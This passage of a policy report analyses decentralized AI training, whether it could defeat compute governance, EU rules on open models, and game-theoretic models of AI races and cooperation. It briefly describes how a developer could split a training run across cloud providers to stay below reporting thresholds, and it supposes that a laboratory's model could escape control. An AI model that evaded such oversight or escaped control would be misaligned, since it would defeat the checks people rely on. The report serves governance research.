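| INTELLECT-1 | Yes | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 |
| Consilience | Yes | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 |
| Covenant-72B | Yes | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 |
| Pluralis-8B | Yes | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 |
| Orion-100B | Yes | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 |
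| Marin (planned) | No | 535 billion | 18.75 trillion | 2.7 × 10^24 |
| Kimi K2.5 | No | about 1 trillion | about 30 trillion | 5.8 × 10^24 |
| Grok 4 | No | unknown | unknown | 5 × 10^26 |

Parameter counts can be a poor guide to how much compute a training run used. Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Cruz's team stopped training it after two days because of the cost, when it had used about 1/700 as much compute as Covenant-72B. In May 2026, Victor reported in *Bittensor This Week* an even larger demonstration, with 176 billion parameters on just four machines. Pluralis, a company that wants participants to own models collectively, attracted the most contributors, with 330 machines, but its model is small.

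Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. With so much less compute, Covenant-72B performed only slightly better than a model from 2023. In March 2026 it scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B from July 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have enjoyed using it in 2023 or 2024. None of the models trained this way is close to the twelve-month limit for a near-frontier developer, whereas Marin's planned compute is at least comparable to that of some companies within that limit.

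Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier runs. If both trends continued, the internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI thinks bandwidth won't prevent this, but doubts that decentralized networks can gather enough chips this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, at its peak could have completed a training run of about 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, in 100 days.

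Decentralized training has shown little sign of 20-fold growth since Covenant-72B. Nous Research's *The Next Phase of Psyche* says the company moved on from Consilience to training several models in parallel. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a June 2026 survey, still found the method most promising for models of a few billion parameters.

### When the managers leave

Covenant AI organised and ran Covenant-72B on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own currency. The company left the network in April 2026. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant's founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly keeping control of the network and cutting off payments to Covenant's projects. Steeves replied that he had no power to suspend payments, according to The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions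 after Covenant AI exit* (2026).

If Dare is right, a government could have stopped the network's training runs by giving orders to one man. Even if Steeves is right, the run depended on a validator and on storage from Cloudflare, a large American company.

Participants then restarted Covenant's projects from the public code, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by a company that sells services to blockchain developers. They planned a model with a trillion parameters for May. The one they finished in August had 8.6 billion, and dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* documents no safety training for it. If Covenant AI had promised to test its models for dangerous capabilities, the promise wouldn't have bound the developers of this later model. But those developers aren't all anonymous, since the model's technical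 report lists Steeves as the first author.

A different design could make copying harder. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) proposes that participants train and use a model together without anyone assembling the full weights. Nobody could then leave with a working copy, so a rule adopted by the whole network might last. But if the network refused to adopt one, there would be no single holder whom a court could order to delete the model.

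### Reaching people who cannot sign

Treaties often cover people who never signed them. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, each member state must prohibit everyone on its territory from making chemical weapons and punish those who do. An AI agreement could work the same way, so the 70 or more participants in Covenant-72B wouldn't each need to consent. But their governments would need to be able to find them and willing to act.

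Duties on the publisher of a base model, the original model that others adapt, are probably the most effective. A publisher can test the model with its safeguards removed and leave dangerous material out of the training data. Moonshot did something similar when it weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before release. These measures work only before publication, because nobody can recall published weights. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly accepted standard for deciding which models are safe to publish.

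Websites such as Hugging Face can check uploads and remove dangerous models, which makes them harder to find, but people can still share copies elsewhere. When Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, people shared it over BitTorrent, which passes files directly between users' computers. The largest models are harder to share this way and harder to run. Even at 4 bits per parameter, Kimi K3 would take up 1.4 terabytes, and running it requires far more memory than a home computer has.

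Most people who want to run or retrain such a model therefore have to rent chips. Governments could require cloud companies to check customers' identities and report large training runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could split a run among several providers to keep each part below the reporting threshold, much as money launderers split up deposits. Orion-100B already used chips from several providers, though not to avoid detection.

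This kind of evasion is expensive at large scale. At Orion-100B's speed, a run of 10^25 operations in 100 days would need about 14,500 of the same chips, which would cost more than $40 million to rent. A group with that much money is likely to have a bank account and a legal identity, and to be within reach of some government.

Licences are weaker than any of these. Covenant-72B and Teutonic-I both use the Apache licence, which allows almost any use. Stricter terms are hard to enforce, and people who intend to commit crimes with a model are unlikely to obey its licence.

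### What the EU asks of open models

The European Union's AI Act places most duties on the original publisher. Providers of general-purpose models must give regulators and downstream companies technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. A provider doesn't have to supply the documentation if it makes the weights public and its licence lets people freely use, change and share the model.

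This exemption ends if a model poses systemic risk. The provider must then test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not the weights are open. Özcan and colleagues note that the EU's voluntary code of practice emphasises safeguards and documentation before release because open models are hard to monitor afterwards.

Someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the change is substantial. The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the compute used to train the original model. For Kimi K2.5, that would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations, four times the compute used to train Covenant-72B. Removing a model's safeguards takes only a tiny fraction of this, so the rule does not cover nearly anyone who does it. Kimi K2.5 is also below the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations, although the Commission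 can designate individual models below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

A decentralized network isn't necessarily exempt from the EU's AI Act. Under the Commission's guidelines, a language model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations, as Covenant-72B's did, and the coordinator of a joint project usually counts as the provider. The Commission can fine providers and order a model off the EU market.

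### Encryption in the 1990s

The United States once tried to control encryption, another kind of software that anyone could copy. Encryption scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. In the early 1990s, American export law classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies needed a licence to send it abroad.

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program, and copies soon spread to other countries over the internet. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for three years, then closed the case in 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed the program's source code as a book, because the export rules didn't cover books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and turned it back into working software.

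In 1993 the government also proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt phone calls but leave the authorities a way to decrypt them. The researcher Matt Blaze found a flaw that let users defeat this access, and few people bought the chip. In court, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein argued that publishing encryption code was free speech. A federal judge agreed in 1996, and so did an appeals panel in 1999, but the full court later withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. Meanwhile, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000 the government lifted most of its restrictions on published source code.

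The controls did work on companies for a while. Netscape and Microsoft sold deliberately weakened browsers abroad for years, while anyone who wanted strong encryption could download PGP. In 2015, researchers found that many websites still accepted the weakened keys, which attackers could exploit.

The encryption precedent suggests that rules against sharing published weights would fail, especially if foreign developers released similar models. It is weaker evidence against rules on training, because training a near-frontier model takes far more than the one programmer and personal computer that were enough to write PGP. Only two countries have near-frontier AI developers, whereas many had their own encryption developers.

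### Would they make a general agreement unenforceable?

Some researchers think that decentralized developers will eventually defeat any general agreement. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites Mueller, who calls AI compute "just distributed computing" and argues that governing it would require total control of distributed computing infrastructure, which is unrealistic. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) argues that current policies assume dangerous models need large, visible clusters of chips, an assumption undermined by small, open and decentralized models. Supporters of decentralized training agree about the effect but welcome it. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) says that training on consumer hardware would directly attack the bottleneck that makes compute governance possible.

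The opposing view is that these developers matter little because they depend on a few well-funded organisations. Prime Intellect's training run on 800 machines started from Alibaba's model, and Marin needed a donor. If the main publishers stopped releasing weights, people who modify models would be left with increasingly outdated ones.

For an agreement on the pace of frontier development, the second view is clearly right at present. Networks with a thousandth of the leaders' compute have no influence on that pace. An agreement to contain dangerous capabilities is more vulnerable, because the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling. Suppose a capability currently requires as much compute as was used to train Grok 4. If the requirement falls tenfold a year, a network the size of Covenant-72B's could reach the capability in three years without growing. If network runs also grew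 20-fold a year, they could reach it in about 16 months. If the requirement only halved each year and the networks didn't grow, reaching it would take ten years. These estimates assume that networks learn of improvements as soon as the leaders do, so the real times would probably be longer.

The most important unknown is therefore how much compute the smallest dangerous model needs, and how quickly that amount is falling. Another is whether anyone completes a training run over the internet much larger than Covenant-72B. A run of 10^25 operations would show that networks can gather serious resources. Researchers could also measure how much hacking or biology skill reinforcement learning on scattered machines can add to a published model. If it can add a lot, testing the base model before release won't be enough.

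As long as companies such as Moonshot and DeepSeek keep publishing models only months behind the frontier, few people who want a dangerous capability will train a much weaker model over the internet.

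## Do more competitors make an AI race more dangerous?

Companies and governments, unlike a loose network of volunteers, can sign an agreement, but they may prefer to race. Most formal models imply that a race gets more dangerous as competitors join, although in one model the danger is greatest with two competitors. The models differ mainly in whose carelessness can cause a catastrophe and in how much a developer gains by coming first. The probabilities calculated from these models depend on assumed inputs, so they can help compare scenarios but aren't forecasts.

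### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

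A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the *enmity* between teams. If e is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, another team's success is as bad to it as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε / μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But if the team would have won anyway, which happens with probability 1/n, the cut makes a disaster more likely by ε. The gain and the cost balance when

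s × e / μ = 1 / n, or equivalently s = μ / (e × n),

with s never going above 1. If μ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. A team in a larger field is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause the disaster, while the advantage of cutting safety stays the same.

Teams may instead know only their own capability, or everyone's. The table applies the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues to all three cases, with an enmity of 0.5. When μ is 1, a team can gain as much by dropping all its precautions as by going from the lowest capability to the highest. When μ is 4, capability matters four times as much.

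| What teams know | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 4 | 5 teams, μ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

Adding teams makes the race safer only when each team knows just its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more competitors. The benefit is small, because going from two teams to five reduces the danger only when it is already about 5 percent or less.

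When all capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ / e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its capability lead over the runner-up. Extra teams increase the danger because they shrink the average lead, μ / (n + 1). Diffusion can therefore make a race more dangerous without new entrants if it brings the runner-up closer to the leader. The leading companies are much closer together now than in 2023.

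The teams are always safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability. This is compatible with Olson's view that better information helps groups cooperate, because he meant information about who is contributing, not about who is ahead. Inspectors who reported both could strengthen an agreement while intensifying the race.

### Splitting a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe but delays AGI. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of the total into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

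Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value. An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that winning is worth 10 to a firm and that a catastrophe costs it 30, whoever causes it. If the chance of catastrophe is p, the expected value of winning is

10 × (1 − p) − 30 × p,

which is positive only if p is below 25 percent. Now suppose that extra competitors have pushed p up to 50 percent. Winning is then worth −10. But if a rival wins, the firm faces the same risk with no prize, which is worth −15. It would therefore rather win than lose, although it would be better off still if nobody built AGI.

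Dziuda gave this explanation to UChicago Harris (2026), saying that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." It could also explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions of dollars in the race. Once the number of firms exceeds the critical level, a rule that stopped all of them would benefit the firms themselves.

Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are fewer firms than the critical number, it can also lower the risk of catastrophe, because firms can afford more safety work, but above that number it raises the risk. Cheaper computing attracts new firms and gives each firm more to spend, so it could push an industry past the critical number, where the extra resources make catastrophe more likely.

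Even with few competitors, firms may race when they expect to lose money if the winner takes everything. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes a "suicide region" in which firms invest and deploy as fast as possible despite this expected loss. The first firm to deploy AGI gains a decisive advantage and leaves the second with no control over what follows, so even a small chance of controlling AGI safely is better than none.

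### How much safety is a month's delay worth?

Gan measures the pressure to race by calculating how much a month's delay must reduce danger before a laboratory will accept it. Gan measures danger as cumulative hazard, H, where the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H) and e ≈ 2.718. If a month's delay by every laboratory lowers H by 0.08, Gan values that month at 8 percent.

A laboratory's decision depends on four quantities:

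- N is the number of laboratories.
- r is the monthly discount rate, or how much a laboratory loses because its payoff comes a month later. Gan sets it at 0.25 percent.
- κ measures how strongly the contest for the prize rewards arriving early. At Gan's value of 0.075, a head start of one year multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by 2.5.
- π is the prize's share of everything the laboratories stand to gain if there is no catastrophe. The rest is the value of their businesses whether or not they win. With three laboratories, Gan sets π at 0.5.

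A laboratory that delays by a month loses r through discounting. It also loses some of its chance at the prize, at a cost of κ(N − 1)π / N. In return the world becomes safer, but by only 1/N as much as if every laboratory had delayed. If V is the value of a month's delay by all of them, a laboratory will delay on its own only if

V / N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π / N, or equivalently V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

With three laboratories, this hurdle is 8.3 percent. Under a common rule, they all delay together, so none loses ground to a rival and they count the whole gain in safety. The hurdle for the industry is then r, about a thirty-third as high.

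The table shows how the hurdle and the outcome change with the number of laboratories. The months measure the time from automated machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists.

| Laboratories | Hurdle | Compute spent on capability research | Months | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
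| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 15 | 81% |
| 3, under a common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |

Gan took the 75 percent and the 18 months for three laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then chose κ so that three laboratories would race at that speed. The model itself contributes the comparison with other numbers of laboratories. Going from two to three makes the biggest difference. Adding a fifth changes nothing, because four already devote all the compute they can to research after the 5 percent that Gan reserves for safety.

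More competitors also make a common rule harder to keep. Under the rule, laboratories would accept a delay worth only 0.25 percent a month, whereas a laboratory acting alone would delay only if it were worth 5 percent a month with two laboratories in the race, or over 10 percent with four.

### Does each new laboratory add danger of its own?

In the table, Gan assumes that the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of laboratories, as long as each spends the same share of its compute on research. This is hard to believe if each laboratory trains its own models and any of those models could escape control. Gan therefore also considers a version in which every laboratory carries a fixed hazard, however many others there are.

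In that version, a laboratory's own restraint matters no less as more laboratories join, but its chance of winning the prize falls. The hurdle peaks at 8.3 percent with three laboratories and drops to about 7.5 percent with five. Each laboratory may therefore spend a smaller share of its compute on research as the field grows.

The total risk can still rise, because each additional laboratory is another source of danger. Five laboratories would each have to lower their own hazard by 40 percent to keep the total where it was with three. In Gan's calculations, which cover one to five laboratories, they don't slow down enough to do that, and the total risk rises with each laboratory added. Gan presents this as a numerical result for these cases, not a general law.

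### What one laboratory's restraint achieves

A company that worries about the race could slow down by itself. In Gan's model of three laboratories, one laboratory acting alone achieves 27 to 30 percent of the reduction in risk that the same limit would achieve if all three adopted it. If one laboratory cuts its research to the level of the common rule, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent of their compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. If all three follow the rule, it falls to 6 percent. If one laboratory cuts its research only to 10 percent of its compute, the chance falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three do so.

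When one laboratory slows down slightly, its rivals are more likely to slow down too if there are few of them. With N laboratories, the rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value of each laboratory's business without it, and speed up if it is worth less. With two laboratories, the rival always slows down. For rivals to slow down in a larger field, the prize must be worth more than three times as much as each business when there are three laboratories, eight times when there are four, and 15 times when there are five.

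Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more hopeful about restraint by one firm. In their model, if a firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors slow down, which may leave all of them better off. Such a commitment is hard to make convincing, because in Gan's model a laboratory that has promised to follow the common pace would gain by speeding up again.

Rules that cover only safety work also have a limited effect. If all laboratories in Gan's model must spend 25 percent of their compute on safety instead of 5 percent, they put all the rest into research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. Adding a common rule on research would lower it to 4 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, to have little effect on the race, because it provides for safety audits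 but doesn't limit speed.

### When two competitors are the worst case

Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, reached the opposite conclusion about the number of competitors. In the model, each player decides how tightly to restrict its own technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player goes past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe, so the risk depends on the player with the loosest restrictions. If there is no catastrophe, the players compete for a prize, and a parameter α determines how much the contest favours the strongest technology.

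The table uses Polborn's formula for a prize worth a tenth of what a catastrophe would cost.

| Players | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21% |

A single developer would have nobody to beat and no reason to take risks, so the danger begins when a second developer enters and falls as more join. It falls because a catastrophe is just as bad for a developer however many others die with it, but a small gain in capability is less likely to win the race when there are more competitors.

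In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, by contrast, only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, so a team that will probably lose can cut safety at little risk to itself. That assumption fits a race that ends as soon as a team builds a decisive system. Polborn's assumption seems closer to the present industry, in which many companies deploy advanced models and any of them could have a serious accident. But Polborn counts only the largest of these risks. If laboratories can fail in separate ways, the risks add up, as in Gan's version with a fixed hazard for each laboratory.

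The result also assumes that newcomers are no more eager to win than the existing players. Suppose two players face the 42 percent risk in the table, and a third player, who values the prize twice as highly, joins them. The risk rises to 56 percent, because the others match the newcomer's recklessness to avoid losing. Diffusion brings in developers with different motives, so a larger field is more likely to include an unusually eager one.

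Polborn's figures also describe the safest stable outcome. Total recklessness is always stable too, because a player gains nothing from restraint if another player has dropped all restrictions. Polborn later co-wrote *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, in which more firms do make the race riskier, so the two results reflect different assumptions rather than a dispute between researchers.

### When competitors hold back

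Deploying first is not always best. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms, each with an AI system that may be unsafe. Each firm can deploy its system now, or test it privately and decide later. The first to deploy gets a larger share of the market, but its rival learns from its experience whether similar technology is safe. A firm pays for only part of the harm its system does, and it can withdraw a system that turns out to be unsafe.

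When the technology is fairly likely to be safe, the firms may both deploy earlier than would maximise their joint profits. If it is riskier, one or both may wait for the other to try first, even though their joint profits would be higher if both deployed. If it is riskier still, neither deploys, which is also what they would choose if they decided together.

The two firms are more likely to deploy prematurely when deploying first brings a bigger advantage. They are also more likely to do so when their systems are similar, because if one firm's system is safe, its rival probably has a safe system to beat too. Distillation may add to this pressure by making followers' models more like the leaders'.

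In some cases, each firm rushes only because it fears that the other will. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by FOMO, the "fear of missing out". An agreement should be easier to keep here, because a firm that trusts its rival to wait would rather wait too.

The model has only two firms, so it can't show whether a third would make the others rush or wait. It also assumes that firms can withdraw an unsafe system, which they can't do once its weights are openly released.

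Two firms may also pause without any formal agreement. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms whose AI can advance faster than safety research. Once AI gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the firms are equally advanced, both pause when their AI is slightly past the safe level, but race when it is far past it. Faster progress in safety makes pausing more likely. Cooperation between even two firms may therefore depend on acting early.

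### An experiment with pairs of players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people race in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 of them. In each round, a player could advance one step safely or one and a half steps unsafely, and the unsafe choice also paid more. Unsafe choices increased the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

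Players took about as many risks when the maximum was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent. They were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind. The evidence about falling behind is weaker, and the researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance.

Every race had two players, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of adding competitors. It does suggest how the number of competitors might matter, since in a field of ten, nine developers are behind the leader. But players risked only their own winnings, whereas a catastrophe caused by one AI developer would also harm the others.

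### How much depends on the prize?

The models disagree about whether adding competitors makes the race more dangerous, but in all of them reducing the pressure to win makes it safer. The table starts with three competitors in each model, then shows the chance of catastrophe if one leaves, or if all three stay but the pressure to win is halved. Halving the pressure means halving the enmity e from 0.5 in Armstrong and colleagues' model (with μ at 1 and everyone's capability public), halving κ in Gan's, and halving α from 30 in Polborn's.

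| Model | Three competitors | Two competitors | Three competitors, half the pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | 53% | 42% | 32% |
| Gan | 75% | 53% | 49% |
| Polborn | 39% | 42% | 24% |

In each row, halving the pressure lowers the danger more than removing a competitor does. The rows aren't directly comparable, because halving the pressure means something different in each model.

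Without a prize for speed, the number of competitors matters much less. In Gan's model, three laboratories would then have a 12 percent chance of catastrophe, and it would take 33 to raise the hurdle as high as three do when they compete for the prize. A firm that gained nothing by winning would also have no reason to join a race at an expected loss.

A common rule still reduces risk when there is no prize, although by less. Each laboratory still ignores part of the danger it creates for the others, so the chance of catastrophe is 12 percent, compared with 6 percent under a common rule. If racing carries a 25 percent chance of catastrophe instead of the 75 percent in Gan's main scenario, the prize's average share of the extra risk falls from 65 to 44 percent, and this shared hazard accounts for the rest. If each laboratory is a separate source of accidents, more laboratories can also increase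 the total risk even when none of them is racing for a prize.

So far, no single company has won the whole commercial prize. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each led the field and stayed in business after losing the lead. That could change if a company's best AI systems help it build the next ones faster. Choi and colleagues note that this feedback loop might let a leader keep extending its lead, which would make race models with a winner-take-most prize more relevant.

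Developers could also agree to narrow the gap between winning and losing. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a profit-sharing pledge to the model by Armstrong and colleagues. Suppose enmity is 0.8 and the winner must give half its prize to causes that every firm values at 0.6, on a scale where its own victory is worth 1. The firms behave as if enmity were 0.5. With five teams, public capabilities and μ at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 79 to 67 percent.

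Bova and colleagues found that firms have the most to gain from such a pledge when the race is most dangerous. To reassure firms that they won't be the only ones giving up profits, the pledge would take effect only after every competitor had signed. Each new competitor could therefore block it.

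## Do small groups really cooperate better than large ones?

Small groups often cooperate better than large ones, but mainly when each member's benefit shrinks as the group grows. When that benefit stays the same, large groups have sometimes done better in experiments. Size alone can still make cooperation harder, because each member of a large group has to trust many others at once.

Most of the evidence comes from price cartels, relations between states and laboratory games. Unlike most race models, it covers parties that, like AI developers, deal with each other repeatedly and can retaliate later against a rival that breaks an agreement.

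### When the threat of retaliation is enough

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) explains how firms can keep prices high without a contract. Suppose n equal firms charge the same high price and share a total profit of 1 in each round. A firm that charges slightly less takes every customer and earns the whole profit for one round, but the others then cut their prices to cost, and no firm makes a profit again.

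Let δ be the weight a firm puts on the next round, so that if δ is 0.9, a dollar next round is worth 90 cents now. Keeping to the high price is worth 1/n in every round, or 1 / (n(1 − δ)) in total, and cheating is worth 1. A firm therefore keeps to the price if

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

The weight must be at least 0.5 with two firms, 0.8 with five and 0.9 with ten. An extra firm weakens the cartel because each firm then earns less by cooperating and can take more from the others by cheating.

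Even the threshold for ten firms isn't very demanding. They could keep their prices high as long as the interest rate was below 11 percent per round, and a round lasts only as long as it takes the others to notice cheating and react. But meeting the threshold makes lasting cooperation possible, not certain. If every firm expects the others to cheat, they all will.

A shared good can work differently. Suppose each of *n* members has one unit per round, which it can keep or contribute, and every contributed unit returns *a* to each member, including the one that gave it. If *a* is less than 1, a member that contributes gets back less from its own unit than the one unit it gave. If *na* is more than 1, everyone is still better off when all contribute than when none do. As in the cartel, one defection ends cooperation for good.

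A defector gains 1 − a once and loses na − 1 in every later round. The general threshold in Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025), in *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, then becomes

δ ≥ (1 − a) / (a(n − 1)).

The table compares the cartel with two versions of the shared good. In one, each unit produces a total benefit of 1.5, which the members divide. In the other, each unit gives every member 0.75, no matter how many members there are.

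| Members | Price cartel | Shared good, total benefit fixed | Shared good, benefit per member fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.04 |

New members make cooperation harder when they dilute the others' benefit. When they don't, as in the last column, cooperation gets easier because each new member adds to what a defector would lose. In *The effect of group size on public good provision in a repeated game setting*, Pecorino (1999) found that the required weight can fall towards zero as a group grows.

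That result is sensitive to small changes. Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, added a small fixed cost of taking part to a model of firms lobbying for tariffs, and cooperation broke down in large groups. In Wang and Zudenkova's (2014) model, members are sometimes temporarily unable to contribute, and adding members helps small groups but harms large ones.

Gan's race model includes both versions of the shared good. Adding laboratories makes one laboratory's restraint less valuable if the total danger is fixed, but not if each laboratory adds its own hazard. Competition for the prize is more like the cartel.

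### Why numbers hinder states

No court can force states to keep their agreements, so these agreements also depend on retaliation. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) identified three obstacles to cooperation that grow with the number of states.

States have to find out what the others want and negotiate terms. In the Cuban missile crisis, two governments had to do this, and they avoided war. In 1914, it was far harder because many governments had to work out who mattered, what each wanted and what all of them could accept.

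States also have to recognise defectors and respond to them. Governments can't always detect violations of an arms control agreement, or even agree on what counts as one. A larger group is also more likely to include a state that cares little about the future, or one whose government is too weak at home to retaliate. Oye notes that many pessimistic forecasts about the spread of nuclear weapons rest on similar reasoning.

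Finally, they have to punish a defector without hurting everyone else. With two states, retaliation falls only on the one that cheated. In a larger group, ending cooperation also harms the members that kept their promises and may lead them to defect as well.

In the shared-good example, the threat to retaliate quickly becomes harder to believe as the group grows. Suppose that *a* is 0.75 and one member stops contributing. In a group of two, the other member gets 0.75 per round if it keeps contributing and 1 if it stops, so it does better by retaliating. In a group of ten, the other nine get 6.75 each if they keep contributing but only 1 each if they all stop. They would do better to tolerate the defection, so their threat to stop is hard to believe, and the very low threshold for ten members depends on that threat.

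A group can avoid this problem if it can punish only the defector. In *Group Size, Coordination, and the Effectiveness of the Punishment Mechanism*, Xu, Cadsby and colleagues let participants punish one another individually in groups of 4 and 40. When the return per member was the same, punishment remained effective in the larger groups and improved results more than it did in the smaller ones.

Oye suggested two other remedies. One is to agree in advance on what counts as defection. NATO members and Japan did this through CoCom, a committee that kept a list of goods its members would not sell to the Soviet Union. The other is to cooperate in a smaller group, although this usually reduces the gains, and states left outside may try to undermine the agreement. A smaller group also fails for an embargo, because a single supplier outside the group can sell the target the banned goods. An agreement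 to contain a dangerous AI capability has the same weakness.

### Experiments with shared goods

Isaac and Walker (1988), in *Group Size Effects in Public Goods Provision*, separated the effect of group size from the effect of smaller individual returns. Participants divided tokens between a private account, which paid only them, and a group account, which paid every member either 30 or 75 percent of each token's private value.

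Isaac and Walker found that groups of ten free-rode more than groups of four when the larger size came with a lower return. When the return was the same, they found no statistical evidence that size mattered. If anything, the groups of ten contributed slightly more.

Ten people is still a small group, so *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods* (Isaac, Walker and Williams, 1994) tested groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100 in 87 experiments with 1,908 students. Each student had 50 tokens in each of ten rounds. In most of the experiments, each round lasted several days and students earned up to three extra points on a course grade instead of cash. A student who missed a round was counted as contributing nothing.

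At a return of 30 percent, groups of 40 and 100 contributed a larger share of their tokens than groups of 4 and 10. At 75 percent, group size made no clear difference. Playing for grade points instead of cash doesn't seem to explain the larger groups' higher contributions, because three groups of 40 that played for cash contributed even more.

When the return per member is held constant, large groups do have much more to gain from cooperating. At a return of 30 percent, full cooperation would earn each member an extra 10 cents per round in a group of four, but $14.50 in a group of 100. A contributor comes out ahead once four members contribute everything, and four members are all of the smaller group but only 4 percent of the larger one. When Isaac and colleagues cut the return to 3 percent in groups of 40, contributions fell.

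Later results are mixed. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite an experiment by Diederich and colleagues with 1,110 people, in which larger groups contributed more. In another they cite, by Nosenzo and colleagues, groups of eight cooperated better than groups of four when the return on contributions was low, but worse when it was high.

### Experiments with competing sellers

Small groups have a clearer advantage in experimental markets, where cooperation means producing less to keep the price up. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reports experiments on markets with two to five firms. Pairs colluded to some extent, while groups of three tended to produce as much as theory predicts without collusion. Groups of four or five never colluded, and some produced more than the theory predicts.

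When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth let markets run for 1,200 rounds, pairs gradually learned to collude, but no group of four did so permanently.

In these markets, however, adding firms also changes the incentives. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) calculated the ratio of what a firm gains from collusion to what it could gain by cheating on it. In the usual design, this ratio is 0.89 with two firms and 0.64 with four. When they changed the payoffs so that the ratio was 0.64 for two, three and four firms, average output and profit no longer depended on the number of firms.

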